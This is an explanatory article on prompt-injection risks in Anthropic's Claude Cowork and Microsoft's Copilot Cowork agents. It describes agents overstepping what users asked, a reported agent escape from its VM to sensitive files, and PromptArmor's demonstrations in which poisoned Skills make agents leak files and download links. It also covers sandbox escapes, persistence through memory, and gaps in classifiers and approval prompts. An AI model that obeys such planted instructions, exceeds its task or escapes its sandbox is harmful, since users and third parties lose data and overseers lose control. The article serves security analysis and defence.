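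Anthropic claims that the model had nothing anomalous to catch in either this exercise or the Cowork attack. The claim is more convincing for this exercise, because the Cowork instructions came from a file, and Claude often refused such instructions in the tests reported on Embrace The Red.

Classifiers help more in some settings than in others. In browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that its improved safeguards cut attackers' success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, safeguards only cut the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

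Safeguards also take time and block some legitimate work. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks commands in place of the user. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude does more than the user asked. Anthropic could make the classifier stricter, but it would presumably then block more legitimate work.

### Asking the user

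An agent could ask for permission before every step, but people would soon approve almost everything, as Claude Code's users did. Answering Willison's question about his drafts took 44 web searches. If the agent had asked before each one, few people would have read the last request as carefully as the first.

Anthropic cut Claude Code's requests for permission by 84% by putting the agent in a sandbox where it could work freely within limits. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working.

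That takes someone who can tell when the agent is going wrong. Anthropic expects this to become harder, even for programmers, as models write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

Approval also protects users only from actions that trigger a request. PromptArmor's upload triggered none, so even an attentive user had no chance to refuse it. A scheduled task may also run with nobody watching.

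### What the walls leave open

Isolation protects files even if nobody notices the attack, because hidden instructions, however persuasive, can't make an agent leak a file it can't reach. But the repaired VM still contained much that an attacker could use.

The agent could damage the files in the workspace folder because its job required changing them. Anthropic offers folder settings that allow reading only, or reading and writing without deletion. A read-only folder is safer, but Cowork can't rename the files in it, and renaming files was one of the tasks Anthropic suggested at launch.

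The token check inspected only requests to Anthropic's API. Code in the VM could still reach the other domains on the allowlist, and the agent could still act through connectors and the browser, often in services where the user had already signed in.

Some tools ran outside the VM. Local MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers are programs on the user's computer that let an agent use things like a local database. Anthropic first put them inside the VM, then moved them out because they were hard to audit there, broke when the VM updated, and sometimes needed to communicate with programs outside it. They run with the same permissions as any other program the user installs.

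An attack can also outlast the session it started in. If the agent saves planted instructions in its memory or the workspace folder, it may read them again the next time it works there. Anthropic expects this to become a bigger problem as agents keep more information between sessions.

The VM contained the agent, but it also hid the agent's activity from the security software that companies use to monitor employees' computers. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

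Researchers have also found weaknesses in Cowork's sandbox. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that on 1 July the security firm Armadin disclosed a way to take control of Cowork's VM on Windows and remove its network restrictions. Anthropic does not consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the user's computer. That is a reasonable reply for the user's own files, which such an attacker can probably read anyway, but it is less reassuring to a company whose security software cannot monitor activity inside the VM.

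According to *Anthropic Claude Cowork permet à son agent IA de s'échapper*, researchers at Accomplish AI reported that same month that a Cowork agent on a Mac had escaped its VM and reached sensitive files. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, writes that Anthropic partially mitigated the issue. This finding looks more serious than Armadin's because the VM was mainly meant to keep the agent away from the rest of the computer.

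Since 6 October, new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run on Anthropic's servers instead of the user's computer. Code that escapes the temporary environment there does not reach the user's computer, and the environment cannot connect to a home or company network. But the local files Claude opens are now sent to Anthropic's servers for processing. Claude can still reach connected folders and any email or documents the user has linked. Anthropic says isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does".

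### Restricting what goes in and out

The remaining approach is to break up the lethal trifecta by limiting what the agent reads or where it can send data. Software can apply these limits more selectively if it tracks where each piece of data came from.

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the work between two models. One writes a short program to carry out the user's request, without reading any untrusted documents. The other extracts details such as figures or addresses from those documents, but it has no tools, so it can't act on what it reads. The software that runs the program labels each value with its origin and checks those labels against a policy before sending anything out.

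If a user had given such a system the property papers and a poisoned document to summarise, the hidden passage might have spoiled the summary. But it could not have added an upload to the program, because the model that wrote the program would never have read the passage.

A system that must plan its steps before it reads a file is less flexible. A request like "Fill in this form according to the notes at the top" is difficult for it, because the steps depend on the notes. Skills are a harder problem, because they exist to give the agent instructions. If the user vouches for a poisoned Skill and the system lets the planning model read it, the attacker can again influence the plan.

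Companies that use Cowork can restrict it more bluntly through its settings. PromptArmor's *Implement Claude Cowork Securely* (2026), a guide from a firm that sells such advice, sorts these settings into three tiers. The most permissive leaves almost everything on. In the middle tier, employees can use only the Skills and plugins (bundles of Skills, connectors and other tools) their organisation has approved, and code can contact only package collections and other approved domains. The strictest tier removes Skills, plugins and connectors, and blocks code from accessing the network.

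Even under the strictest tier, Cowork can work in a local folder, search the web and create files, which would have been enough for Willison's drafts. It could not copy a client's figures from an email into a report, because it would have no connection to the email.

The middle tier would have stopped an employee from uploading PromptArmor's fake property Skill, but not necessarily from uploading an ordinary document containing the same hidden passage. Administrators also cannot assume that every setting works. When PromptArmor tested the blocklist for Claude's browser extension, it did not appear to block the listed sites.

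### The same problem at Microsoft

Microsoft's office agent, Copilot Cowork, can run on Claude models and works with the files, email and chats in a user's Microsoft 365 account. Its documentation says the agent asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that the agent did not ask when the message was going to the user's own account.

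PromptArmor showed that this exception could be exploited, even though users are allowed to see their own files. A poisoned Skill could make the agent send the user a message that leaked download links to an attacker when the user opened it. Microsoft had checked who would receive the message, but its contents could still cause a request to somebody else. Anthropic had made a similar mistake when it treated its own API as a safe destination.

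The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, with an injection that took up five lines of an 81-line file. In those trials, Copilot Cowork chose automatically between two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. When the firm selected Opus 4.7 directly, the same injection worked again and exposed more documents.

Opus 4.7 resisted about 99.9% of single attack attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. That is consistent with PromptArmor's result, because the benchmark averages over many attacks, whereas PromptArmor had one that worked and put it in a file the user had asked the agent to follow. Five trials are too few to establish a precise success rate, but they show that a model that resists most attacks can still be vulnerable to a particular one.

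PromptArmor regards this as a risk of the product's design rather than a specific bug. The risk arises because an agent can send users messages from their own accounts. Administrators can stop the leaked links from working by blocking downloads of sensitive files. That gives up quite a lot, because employees would then have to view those files in a browser and could not print them or open them in Word or Excel.

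### Cowork's safeguards in late 2026

Cowork now combines most of these defences. Besides the training and the scanning of incoming text, it has an "Automatically approve" mode in which Claude reviews each action before taking it. Cowork asks before permanently deleting a file or starting to use an application on the user's screen. Its web-fetching tool opens only search results and addresses the user has shared, which makes it harder for an attacker to send the agent to a page they have chosen.

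These safeguards have important exceptions. The action review skips connector tools the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connector marks them as destructive. In the "Skip all approvals" mode, nothing reviews the agent's actions. When Claude operates the user's screen, no sandbox separates it from the applications. It can use an approved application to change or delete files outside the connected folders, and the deletion prompt does not cover those actions.

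Administrators can turn off web search and the Chrome extension, forbid the more permissive approval modes, choose which Skills and connectors people may use, and send records of Cowork's activity to their own monitoring systems. On the Enterprise plan they can also have Skills and plugins scanned for malicious content at installation. The scan might catch a document like PromptArmor's if an employee installed it as a Skill, but it doesn't cover emails that Claude reads later.

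### Wait, or use it anyway?

The French government's computer emergency team, CERT-FR, advised organisations to wait. *MacSouverain's Ton agent IA a les clés de ta maison (2026)* quotes its bulletin of 13 April 2026 as saying that the use of autonomous personal assistants on work computers "doit être proscrit" (must be prohibited). It names Claude Cowork and OpenClaw. Anthropic had made Cowork generally available four days earlier.

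The bulletin gives this advice only "en l'état" (as things stand), until the product is stable and proven. It also recommends giving agents as little access as possible, running them in a sandbox, and having a person approve any action on the system. The bulletin does not mention Claude Code, which has much the same access to a user's files and network, but MacSouverain argues that the same conditions should apply to it.

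Anthropic argues for using agents while limiting the damage they can do. It separates the chance that something goes wrong from the harm that would follow. Better training and safeguards have reduced the chance, but the possible harm keeps growing as agents gain more access. The benefit of using them is growing too, because they can now do work that used to require a person or even a team. Anthropic thinks the case for adoption is strong if engineers can put a firm limit on the harm.

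Anthropic uses itself as an example. A year before it wrote this, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access is now routine there, and the company says it makes its developers more productive. The same reasoning can also lead to a refusal, as in April 2026, when Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the potential damage too great.

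Lower success rates do not guarantee fewer successful attacks. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, the reported one-attempt success rate on Gray Swan's tests fell by a factor of about 47. If the tests are comparable and agents then read 47 times as many poisoned documents, about the same number of attacks would succeed. The agents would also have done far more useful work, so this is not a decisive argument against using them, but it makes limiting the damage an attack can do more important.

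Anthropic's argument is easiest to accept when the same organisation benefits and bears the loss, as Anthropic does with its internal services. In PromptArmor's demonstration, Cowork would have saved the user some time on the property papers, but the attack would have exposed the personal details of borrowers who had no say in whether Cowork read the file.
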